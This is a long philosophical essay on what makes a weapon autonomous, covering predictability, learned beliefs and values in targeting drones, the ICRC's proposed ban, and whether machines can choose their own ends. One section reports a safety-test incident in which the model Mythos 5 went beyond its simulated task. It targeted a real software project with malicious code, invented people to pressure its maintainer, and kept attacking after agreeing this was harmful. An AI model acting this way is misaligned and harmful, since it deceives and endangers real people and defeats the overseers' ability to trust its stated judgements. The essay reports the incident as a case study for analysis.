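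The case of the wounded is also a practical worry. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warned in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a combatant might surrender or be injured after someone activates a weapon but before it fires. The weapon might not be able to take the change into account. A weapon could fail in this way and still be as predictable as weapon C, which follows a fixed rule.

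### Predictable people

Autonomy does not require unpredictability. If it did, people of firm character would be less autonomous than anyone else. An army doctor who always treats the worst injured first, including enemy prisoners, is predictable to her colleagues and to an officer who wants her to choose differently. She is still as much in charge of her own conduct as a doctor who decides by mood. She is predictable because she has thought about what a doctor owes to patients and acts on the answer.

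People can also be predictable for reasons that count against their autonomy. An addict may take the same drug every evening while wishing not to. The addict and the doctor might be equally easy to predict, so an observer has to know why each acts to tell which one is self-governing.

Sparrow contrasts autonomous agents with those whose actions are determined "either by their own nature, or by the ends of others". If a settled character counts as someone's nature, this contrast implies that the doctor is not autonomous, which is hard to believe. Sparrow probably means a nature that the agent had no part in forming, like the instinct by which a spider builds its web. The doctor's character came partly from reasoning about her own experience, which is how Sparrow says a fully autonomous agent acquires its ends.

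### What chance adds to control

Philosophers have examined the same question in the debate about free will. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Libertarians about free will hold that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Their opponents reply with the luck objection: if nothing about a person settles what she will do, then which thing she does is a matter of luck.

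*Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* (2022) gives the example of Maddy, whose reasons for getting up to fetch a beer exactly balance her reasons for staying in her comfortable seat. If those reasons do not determine whether she gets up, the outcome seems to be beyond her control.

R. E. Hobart, the pseudonym of the philosopher Dickinson Miller, made an early and forceful statement of this idea in 1934. He wrote that a lack of determination in someone's actions would be "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss of it". Cyr, in *Taking Hobart Seriously*, argues that Hobart thought free will requires only that an action be determined by its immediate causes, such as the person's state of mind, and not that the whole world be deterministic, as many readers have assumed. Cyr considers even that requirement too strict, because an action that was extremely likely but not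 certain, given its immediate causes, might still be free. But he accepts what he takes to be Hobart's main insight, that adding chance to the events leading to an action does not give the agent more control over it.

Suppose engineers modify weapon B so that on one flight in ten, at random, it attacks one of the two lower-ranked vehicles instead of the top-ranked one. An engineer with full access would then have about 0.57 bits of uncertainty about which vehicle B will attack, up from 0. The change makes B less predictable, but it also makes B's attacks depend less on its own values, and so reduces any self-government B had.

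Libertarians have replies to the luck objection, and the debate continues, but they do not say that any chance event makes an action free. Cyr cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's remark that if determinism rules out free will, so would a world in which everything was determined except one distant particle. Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell have defended libertarian free will against the luck objection, and *The Disutility of Indeterminism* points out in reply that even on their view, something must constrain small-scale chance before an agent can have control. The two sides disagree about whether autonomy requires some chance, but neither needs to claim that chance alone is enough for it.

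### What does Sparrow mean by "could"?

Sparrow argues that autonomy is more than unpredictability, but he then seems to contradict this by writing that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it is true that it "could" attack the wrong target. He admits that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would require a theory of free will. He adds only that a machine's orders influence its actions without determining them.

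The word "could" might refer to chance, so that an autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target the way a die could land on six. The luck objection counts against this reading, under which a badly made shell would also be autonomous. Or "could" might express ignorance, as when someone says that the keys could be in the kitchen. Autonomy would then again be a limit on what observers know, which is the idea Sparrow has just rejected.

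A better reading is that the weapon is able to depart from its orders and would do so if it had what it considered a good enough reason. The child assassin could spare his victim in this sense, because he would do so if he recognised his neighbour. Similarly, the more a machine's choices depend on its own estimates and goals, the more situations there are in which these would lead it to depart from its orders. Such a machine could still be entirely deterministic, because its orders, internal states and surroundings could together determine what it did, even though its orders alone would not.

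This reading makes sense of the word, but it weakens Sparrow's case for excusing the commander. Suppose a general has studied an autonomous aircraft so closely that he knows it will bomb prisoners whenever guards are scarce. The bombing might still be the aircraft's own act, but a general who sends the aircraft anyway is surely responsible for a massacre he foresaw. The same problem applies to the programmers, whom Sparrow excuses for outcomes that they "could neither control nor predict". His responsibility gap therefore exists only if the machine is unpredictable as well as independent. That may be why the two ideas are easy to confuse in his paper, even though he distinguishes them.

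### Why the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable weapons

Unpredictability matters in law for reasons unrelated to whether a machine governs itself. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. Those that are neither unpredictable nor directly target people would stay legal, with limits on their targets and on where, when and for how long they operate. If every autonomous weapon were unpredictable in this sense, the ban would cover them all and leave none to restrict.

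The legal argument starts from the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, which cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC argues in its position paper that a commander activating a weapon must judge whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. If the commander cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon does, using it amounts to "blind firing". The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning during an attack. It also singles out complex swarms, whose joint behaviour can be predicted only as a range of probabilities, and concludes that swarms relying on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

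The ICRC also says that the user of *any* autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance what it will strike. This is consistent with the ban if the ban concerns the range of possible effects and not the identity of the target. For example, if the radar-hunting drone's receiver works properly, the drone can hit only sources of the listed signals inside the search area, and the crew can check beforehand whether civilian radars there use similar signals.

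On this understanding, the number of bits of uncertainty is a poor guide to legality. A commander could examine all three vehicles, confirm that each was a lawful target with no civilians nearby, and send weapon A, which picks its target by throwing a die. Which vehicle it picked would make no legal difference, at least until the wounded arrived. Weapon B is equally uncertain to an outsider as long as it keeps to those three vehicles. But if its hidden values might also lead it to strike a bus on the next road, the commander cannot check every possible strike.

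The proposed test is not entirely clear about weapons that perform well for reasons nobody can explain. Suppose a camera-guided drone has identified radar vehicles correctly in thousands of trials, but its engineers cannot say what in the images it relies on. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes the demand that an AI system do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. The ICRC's recommended wording covers weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict *and* explain, which suggests that failing any one requirement is enough for a ban. The summary of its 2026 paper uses "or" instead, which a lawyer could read as covering only weapons that fail all three, so states drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two versions.

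Anyone who treats unpredictable weapons as autonomous would also have to say whose predictions count. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) calls a weapon unpredictable if its *operator* cannot predict the outcome of using force, whether because of the weapon's design or because of what happens during use. A well-trained crew might then lawfully use a drone that would be illegal for a crew that had never seen it tested. That makes sense for a rule about who may launch which weapons, but it would be strange for a theory of autonomy, because the drone is the same in both cases.

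A ban on unpredictable weapons would also miss some machines that govern themselves. If Sparrow's vengeful aircraft took revenge so regularly that its commanders could foresee every reprisal, it might count as predictable. The ICRC's separate proposed ban on weapons that target people would still cover it.

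## Can a weapon have beliefs and values that it has learned?

Sparrow's third and fourth conditions require a machine to have states that work as beliefs and values, and to form them partly from experience. The stored number that determines each of weapon D's pseudo-random attacks isn't a belief, because it isn't an estimate of anything. Computer scientists have criteria for autonomous agents that don't mention minds or feelings, and machines built with current techniques can meet them. It is less clear whether "belief" and "value" are the right words for what such a machine has learned.

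### From triggers to agents

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed four marks of an autonomous agent in 2003, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote in their comparison of official definitions:

- Its behaviour tends towards certain results because of constraints or representations inside it, which may come from design, evolution or learning.
- It takes in information and not just force, and it interprets its surroundings and the effects of its actions.
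- It orients itself towards its input, selecting the stimuli it responds to.
- It has internal states that change partly by principles of their own, and its behaviour depends on them.

A contact mine responds only to force, exploding when a boot presses the plate, without interpreting anything. The radar-hunting drone has all four marks even in its basic version. It picks the listed signals out of radio noise, treats a match as a sign of a radar, turns towards the source and stores an estimate of its position. If the radar switches off, the drone can keep flying towards the stored position.

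Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use only three criteria for agency, because they wanted to call something an agent, or even a moral agent, without first settling whether it has mental states. Interactivity means that a system changes its state in response to a stimulus. Autonomy means that it can change its state without one, and adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

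The last two are easy to write as formulas. Let s be the system's internal state, x its input and f the rule that produces the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

The system is autonomous if its state can change when there is no input, written ∅:

f(s, ∅) ≠ s, for at least one state s

It is adaptable if experience can change f. That takes a second rule, g, which revises the first:

f(t+1) = g(f(t), s(t), x(t)), with f(t+1) ≠ f(t) at least some of the time

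### A mine with a timer

An ordinary contact mine stays armed until something presses on it, so f(armed, ∅) = armed and the mine isn't autonomous. If the manufacturer adds a timer that makes the mine harmless after sixty days, the state also includes the number of days left. With no input, "armed, 60 days left" becomes "armed, 59 days left", and eventually "inert".

Taken literally, Floridi and Sanders's criterion classifies the mine as autonomous because of its timer. But the timer only limits how long the mine is dangerous. It doesn't affect whom the mine attacks, so on the fifty-ninth day the mine will blow up a farmer just as it would have on the first. A kitchen timer also meets the criterion. Because a weapon can change state by itself in a part unrelated to targeting, anyone using the criterion to classify weapons should ask whether those changes affect what the weapon attacks. Castelfranchi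 and Falcone's list works better for this case, because a mine with a timer gains an internal state that changes by itself but still receives only force.

Whether the timer makes the mine autonomous depends on how an observer describes the mine. Floridi and Sanders apply their criteria relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. If an engineer treats each pulse of the mine's clock as an input, the mine's state never changes without an input, so the mine is not autonomous at that level.

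Adaptability can disappear in the same way. Suppose a drone's rule contains a set of adjustable numbers, w, which learning alters. The engineer can call w part of the rule, in which case the rule changes. Or the engineer can call w part of the state and write

(s(t+1), w(t+1)) = F(s(t), w(t), x(t))

where F, which now includes the learning procedure, stays the same for ever. The drone behaves identically under both descriptions. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises Floridi and Sanders for characterising agents through such notions as state transitions and interactivity, and the two descriptions of the drone show one difficulty. The criteria give a definite answer only after people agree what counts as input, state and rule. For a weapon, a sensible agreement would be to count as the rule whatever the reviewers approved before release.

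On that understanding, the mines and three versions of the drone compare as follows.

| System | Interactivity | Changes state without input? | Changes its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Minimal | No | No |
| Mine with a timer | Minimal | Yes, by counting down | No |
| Drone with a fixed list of signals | Yes | Yes, for example by turning home after two hours | No |
| Drone with a trained but frozen network | Yes | Yes | Not after release |
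| Drone that learns in the field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The drone with the fixed list heads home because of a timer, much as the mine goes inert. It differs from the mine in how it handles information about targets.

### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

Building on these criteria, Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a given goal, in a changing environment and without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its own transition rules. People deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person, and it can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent intervening. A lethal autonomous weapon is one whose goal is to use force against human beings.

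Taddeo and Blanchard's definition excludes the contact mine because, in their view, a mine pursues no goal and only reacts to a trigger. Adding a timer shouldn't change that. A drone with a fixed target list qualifies, since they say that both rule-based and learning systems can be autonomous.

They leave human control out of the definition and treat it as a way of using the weapon. The drone is therefore no less autonomous when an officer watches it and can cancel its attack. This separation is useful because an army can tighten or relax its supervision without changing the machine. But the "or" in "identify, select or attack", like the one in the UN experts' 2019 conclusion, makes the definition broad enough to include homing missiles and other weapons that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous.

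Taddeo and Blanchard also refer to a *given* goal. Their weapon may change its states and even its rules, but the definition doesn't require it to have any goal beyond the one it received. They wanted a technical account of learning partly to stop people from describing machines as if they were human. Beliefs and values in such a machine can still be defined in equally technical terms.

### An estimate and a ranking

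A learned belief, in the functional sense, is an estimate that the machine has drawn from experience and that guides what it does. Suppose the drone carries bombs and flies home after an attack, so that it survives to learn. It stores the chance, b, that a given bridge shelters a radar vehicle. After inspecting a bridge it records an outcome, o, which is 1 if it finds a radar vehicle and 0 if it doesn't, and it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome:

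new b = b + 0.1 × (o − b)

If b starts at 0.50 and the drone finds radar vehicles under two bridges, the estimate rises to 0.55 and then to 0.595. An empty third bridge lowers it to about 0.54. Evidence about bridges moves the estimate in the right direction, and the drone searches bridges earlier when the estimate is high, so the estimate works as a belief and not only as a record.

A learned value is a ranking of outcomes, or an estimate of their reward, that experience has shaped. Suppose engineers score each attack by the number of enemy radars that stop transmitting. The drone starts with a value of 1.0 for a radar vehicle and 0.8 for a command truck. It then bombs a command truck and three radars stop transmitting, perhaps because their crews no longer receive orders. By the same updating rule, the value of a command truck rises to 0.8 + 0.1 × (3 − 0.8) = 1.02, above the radar vehicle's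 1.0.

To choose a target, the drone multiplies its confidence in each identification by the value of that kind of target. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that one object is a radar vehicle and 90 per cent confident that another is a command truck. Before the change in values, the radar vehicle scores 0.90 and the truck 0.72, so the drone attacks the radar vehicle. After the change, the truck scores 0.918 and the drone attacks the truck instead. A change in belief could have produced the same switch. If the values had stayed the same and mist had cut the drone's confidence in the radar vehicle to 70 per cent, the radar vehicle's score would have fallen to 0.70, just below the truck's 0.72.

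Someone who saw only the attack couldn't tell whether the drone had made a mistaken identification or its ranking had changed. The difference would matter to an investigator, because a mistaken identification calls for better sensors and a changed ranking calls for a review of what the drone is learning to pursue.

The reward estimate is also similar to a belief, because it predicts how many radars will go silent and can be wrong. The engineers chose silent radars as the measure of success. A network can instead learn a ranking from human choices. If trainers show it thousands of pairs of targets, each labeled with the target that experienced officers chose, it will acquire an order of preference that it never checks against a score. In both cases, the machine has learned its values in the functional sense.

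### Learning before release and learning in use

Most machine-learning systems do all or most of their learning before anyone uses them. Engineers train a network on examples, freeze its adjustable numbers and then release it. A drone with a frozen network can still form new beliefs. It may conclude that there is a radar under a particular bridge, store the position, and drop the belief when the camera shows that the object is a tractor. But it can't change how it gets from camera images to such conclusions. A drone that learns in use can change this, which creates legal problems.

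Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to conduct a legal review of every new weapon. According to the Red Cross, this review "entails fully understanding the weapon's capabilities" and foreseeing its effects, notably through testing. Taddeo and Blanchard take the passage from a 2017 report by the UN's disarmament research institute.

Suppose reviewers show 10,000 images of civilian vehicles to a frozen network, one that has stopped learning, and it mistakes 20 of them for radar vehicles, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. That rate applies to the deployed weapon as long as the network stays frozen, at least in conditions like those of the test. If the network keeps learning, the version in use after thirty flights is no longer the one the reviewers tested. A hundred drones that were identical when they left the factory will have learned from different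 flights, so they may need a hundred separate reviews. The enemy can also influence what they learn, for instance by parking decoys beside civilian buses.

Some ways of learning in use are easier to review. Engineers could let the drone learn where to search but keep the list of signals fixed, and reviewers might be able to show that the drone will attack only listed signals, whatever it learns about bridges. Or the drones could bring back their recordings, and engineers could use them to train a new network, test it and release it frozen. The army would still learn from combat, with a delay, and would fly only drones that somebody had reviewed.

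Freezing the network ensures that the system in use is the one that was tested, but the tests may still have missed some of what it learned. Each round of training may also produce different values, even when the aim is the same. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its language model Mythos 5 had somewhat different preferences from earlier models, and that it favoured more creative and narrative tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

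### Are learned preferences consistent?

Researchers have also looked for learned values in language models, which are networks trained to produce text and which nobody gave an explicit ranking of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the largest claims, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and turned the answers into probabilities.

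To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and estimated these so as to fit the choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half. This formula can fit well only if the preferences form something like a single order.

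A model's preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in under 1 per cent of triples in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers' framework separates an agent's utilities from its model of the world, which corresponds to the difference between values and beliefs. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

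One of their findings was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this was partly due to the question format, which gave the model no option to rate the lives as equal. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries on two scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

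The same researchers tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

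Khan and colleagues attribute the answers largely to how the question is asked. That is a fair warning about the ten American lives, but the neutral answers don't prove that the model has no preference. A person who says that tea and coffee are equally good may still choose tea nine times out of ten if those are the only options. The model may also have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to questions about human lives.

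A weapon's apparent preferences can depend on the options its designers give it. If a drone with one bomb sees two vehicles and its software offers only those two targets, it has to pick one even if it has no preference. If the software also lets it fly home, that option serves as a neutral answer, and a drone that seemed to strongly prefer trucks to cars might attack neither. Reviewers who measured its values under one set of options would learn rather little about how it would act under the other.

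Later work has confirmed how much the answer options matter. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which 24 models ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the order implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched, and 0 that they were unrelated. The large model Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2 when it had to choose every time, but about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions about values only. Allowing those answers seems to have removed weak preferences and left the ones that also showed up in the dilemmas.

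But when the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral answers from the rankings, so models that gave many neutral answers left little to correlate, and their low correlations reflect indecision more than inconsistency. Putting a model's own ranking of values into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking either.

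A model's answer to a question about an imaginary dilemma has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Because developers want models to do tedious work, Wang and colleagues think this preference, like several others they found, emerged in training without anyone intending it.

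When the same models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60, after excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. For a set of professional tasks, however, excluding such models reduced the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

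Trained networks can acquire consistent dispositions that nobody programmed, and these tend to become more consistent as the networks become more capable. It is still uncertain how far this consistency extends beyond the situation in which someone measured it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system, because results vary with the prompt, the version and the subject. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves open whether the measured preferences are stable characteristics. These experiments did not involve weapons. A targeting network trained on one narrow job might be steadier than a chatbot, or it might only appear steadier because it has fewer chances to behave inconsistently.

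### A judgement that did not guide the attack

In a July 2026 test, what a model said conflicted more sharply with what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, as its *Incident Report* explains. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model turned to a real software project after its first attempts failed. It submitted malicious code, then invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

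At first the institute couldn't tell to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

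The edits did not lower the rate of attack. The model agreed when asked that attacking would be harmful, but still attacked when left to continue. In its written reasoning, it often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. The Indian Express reports that the institute calls this motivated reasoning. According to Kumari, when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models.

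It is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. It may have believed the target was real and given the harm little weight. Or it may have believed during the attack that the target was simulated, and given a different answer only because someone had asked. It is also possible that the answer and the attack came from processes so loosely connected that no single set of beliefs describes both. The institute cautions that written reasoning can't establish what drove the model's actions, and the institute's evidence covers only cybersecurity tests.

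The choice between these descriptions affects which safeguards are needed. A model that fails to notice a harm needs different ones from a model that notices it and goes ahead, which is why Anthropic's safety researchers look at what a model "appeared to believe". Likewise, the safeguards for a drone that bombed an ambulance would depend on whether it failed to identify the ambulance or identified it and attacked anyway.

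Whichever description is right, the model's statement that an attack would be harmful was poor evidence of what it would do. If a belief is an estimate that guides action, the statement expressed at most a belief that did not affect the attack. An army would learn more about whether a weapon that can answer questions takes account of civilians by replaying its missions with civilians added than by asking it.

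### Beliefs by courtesy?

Many people will feel that a number in a drone's memory isn't really a belief, just as they may say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without meaning it literally. The philosopher John Searle called such cases "as-if" intentionality, in contrast to the way a person's thought is really about something. On this view, the drone's figure of 0.54 is about bridges only because engineers have decided to read it that way.

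That last claim is hasty. The figure rose because the drone's camera detected radar vehicles under bridges, and the drone flies to bridges because of that figure, whether or not an engineer ever reads it. A critic can accept this and still reply that it describes a mechanism, and that a mechanism has no opinions about bridges.

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that nothing more is required. An observer taking this stance assumes that the system is rational and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. Attributing beliefs and desires must also improve the observer's predictions. Dennett illustrated this with a joke about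 a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone could predict that without it.

As with the lectern, attributing beliefs and wishes to the contact mine adds no predictions beyond those we can make from "it explodes when pressed." Adding a countdown to that description is enough to cover the timer. We can predict nearly everything the basic drone does from its list of signals and its flight plan. But an officer who knows that the learning drone has found six radar vehicles under bridges can predict that it will search the next bridge before the open field, without looking at any of the thousands of numbers in its network. "It expects to find radars under bridges" is then the most useful short description available.

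An engineer with enough time could predict the same flight from the numbers alone. Dennett replied to this kind of objection by imagining Martians who could predict a stockbroker's movements from physics. They would still miss that countless different movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, two drones with quite different networks could both expect radars under bridges, and an engineer who described each network separately would miss that shared expectation.

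Researchers can also measure whether attributing beliefs or values to a system helps predict its behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes. The preferences the researchers inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. By Dennett's standard, the inferred preferences are better candidates for the models' own values than the stated ones.

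This standard can also count against attributing beliefs and values to a machine. If reversing the order of two answers reverses a model's preference, attributing that preference to the model predicts little outside one questionnaire. Anyone who relied on Mythos 5's statements about harm would have predicted its behavior poorly. Beliefs and values in Dennett's sense come in degrees, and a weapon could have them about radars and bridges but have none about surrender.

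Dennett's account suits weapons testers because it specifies what would count as evidence of a belief or value. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks that real beliefs or desires require feeling. It also can't show where a value came from. Suppose one drone learned over many flights to rank command trucks above radar vehicles, and an engineer typed the same ranking into another. The two drones would make the same attacks, and the intentional stance would predict both equally well.

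## Can a machine choose its own ends if people gave it its first ones?

The drone that learned to rank command trucks above radar vehicles was still serving a goal that engineers had set. To meet Sparrow's fifth condition, it would need to have chosen its own ends, at least in some sense. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that gets its first ends from people could ever do this, though human beings also start life with ends they didn't choose.

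### Protecting a convoy

Suppose an army gives the drone a broader order, to protect a convoy. Helicopters guard the supply lorries, and enemy radars guide missiles that could shoot the helicopters down. The drone chooses a means when it decides whether to bomb a radar or jam it. It chooses a subordinate goal when it leaves the radars alone for an hour to look for ambushes, because it has calculated that ambushes are now the greater danger to the lorries. To choose a final end, it would have to decide whether to protect the convoy at all.

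Computer scientists sometimes call a program autonomous if it sets its own goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, points out that in one such model the program still adopts goals according to the order of preferences it was given, so it sets only subordinate goals.

An observer who sees a drone abandon the lorries it was protecting may be unable to tell which kind of choice it has made. If the drone's final end is to supply the garrison, it may have left because it learned that the garrison had surrendered, in which case it has dropped only a subordinate goal. If its final end was to protect these lorries, it has either given up that end or malfunctioned.

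In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Dennis (2020) describes how engineers could arrange a machine's goals in a hierarchy. For example, a machine might stop making paper clips once a higher function determined that the world had enough. The highest goal would stay fixed, but Dennis doubts that this rules out full autonomy if the goal is as broad as the good of humanity. That seems right but incomplete. A woman who has always put her children first is no less self-governing for never having changed her mind, but we usually assume that she could have, or that the aim is hers in some other way.

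### The regress

If the drone reconsiders whether to protect the convoy, it needs a standard for comparing that end with others, such as sparing the villagers along the road. If people gave it the standard, its choice seems to carry out their values indirectly. If it chose the standard itself, it needed a further standard to choose by, and the same problem arises. It could choose without any standard, but then it would be no better than the weapon that picks its targets by throwing a die.

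In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that an autonomous machine would have to be able to question every principle its makers gave it. It would need some basis for judging those principles, and it would have to be able to question that basis too, in a regress that continues "ad infinitum". If its makers put any principle beyond question, Bellaby counts the machine as a complex automated system.

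If a machine can't be autonomous because people gave it its first ends, then no human being is autonomous either. A banker might retrain as a nurse because she thinks helping people matters more than money. She may have learned this from her mother, or from a book that moved her because of her inborn temperament. If she traces her values back far enough, she will reach something she didn't choose, since a newborn has no standards to choose by.

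The regress therefore shows that nobody chooses all of their ends from nothing. Anyone who still thinks people can govern themselves must explain how an end can become a person's own when it grew out of ends they never chose. Wheeler notes that this explanation would presumably require an account of the self.

### Endorsing one's own desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on their attitude to it. Two addicts may crave the same drug, but one wishes the craving did not move him, while the other is glad that it does. They have the same first-order desire, for the drug, but different second-order desires about which desires to act on. In Frankfurt's view, the reluctant addict is moved by a force he doesn't identify with, while the willing addict has made the craving his own.

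Second-order desires stop the regress only if people don't also have to choose them. Critics asked why a desire should count as what the whole person wants just because it is about another desire, when it too may come from fear or upbringing. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that higher-order desires would make no difference.

A machine could meet a weak version of this condition. Engineers could add a second program that reviews the drone's ranking of targets and approves or changes it. If the drone ranks bridges highly because radar crews hide there, the reviewing program might lower their ranking if it detects refugees sheltering there too. But agreement between two programs seems too little to make the drone wholehearted. To endorse its ranking, the drone would probably have to care about the outcome, which may require sentience.

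### Ann and Beth

Another approach is to examine how people acquired their values. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of Ann, who works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it, and her equally talented colleague Beth, who has thought carefully for years about her life and values many things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed to give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and on reflection approves of her new values just as fully.

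Mele argues that Beth is not as autonomous as Ann, even though she endorses her values, because of how she acquired them. Frankfurt disagreed. He accepted that a person could be responsible for what he did after manipulators had given him a whole new character.

According to Mele, a value isn't authentically a person's own if she was compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion. A value is compelled if her psychology prevents her from getting rid of it or greatly weakening it, or even from creating the conditions in which she could. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to give him an unshakeable disgust for cigarettes has arranged the compulsion himself, so Mele's condition for inauthenticity doesn't apply to him.

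### Values that engineers installed

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, use Mele's account to argue that robots, as products of engineering, cannot be autonomous in the way that moral responsibility requires. They had set out the argument in more detail in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). There they grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. This is a good strategy, because when critics say that robots lack some capacity, roboticists tend to promise it in the next generation. The argument then runs as follows:

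1. A robot with no objective would do nothing, and would not even learn.
2. Engineers must therefore program in at least one pro-attitude, meaning a value, desire or preference. In a learning robot, this might be a reward function, the score it tries to maximise.
3. The robot cannot shed this attitude.
4. The attitude guides what the robot learns and does from then on.
5. The robot's actions therefore grow out of compelled attitudes, so it is not autonomous.

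Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for anyone to override. Mele anticipated this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values already in place. He counts those values as compelled too if the agent cannot shed them.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast a robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of bloodshed he begins to question his actions, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They find this change plausible for a man but ask whether anyone could even imagine a robot going through it.

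The weak point is the claim that the robot cannot shed its first attitude, which they say only seems true. An agent may need a value to start with and still be able to drop it later. The mercenary also started with values that someone else gave him.

A reward function is also an odd example of a desire. In much of machine learning, only the training procedure uses the score, to adjust the numbers in a network. Once engineers freeze the network, the drone can fly without anything computing the score. Its choices then depend on the dispositions that training produced, which may not match the score exactly. Still, a frozen network can't revise those dispositions, so Hakli and Mäkelä may be right about it for a simpler reason than the one they give.

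Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of the compulsion need not be an intelligent designer. But then evolution could compel people too. Most parents cannot shed their love for their children, and they did not arrange to have it. If one compelled attitude took away the autonomy of everything that grew out of it, parents would not be acting autonomously when they protected their children. Hakli and Mäkelä reply to this kind of objection that outside influences shape everyone, so what matters is how they do so. They therefore need to show that training a machine is more like brainwashing than like bringing up a child.

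### Is training a kind of education?

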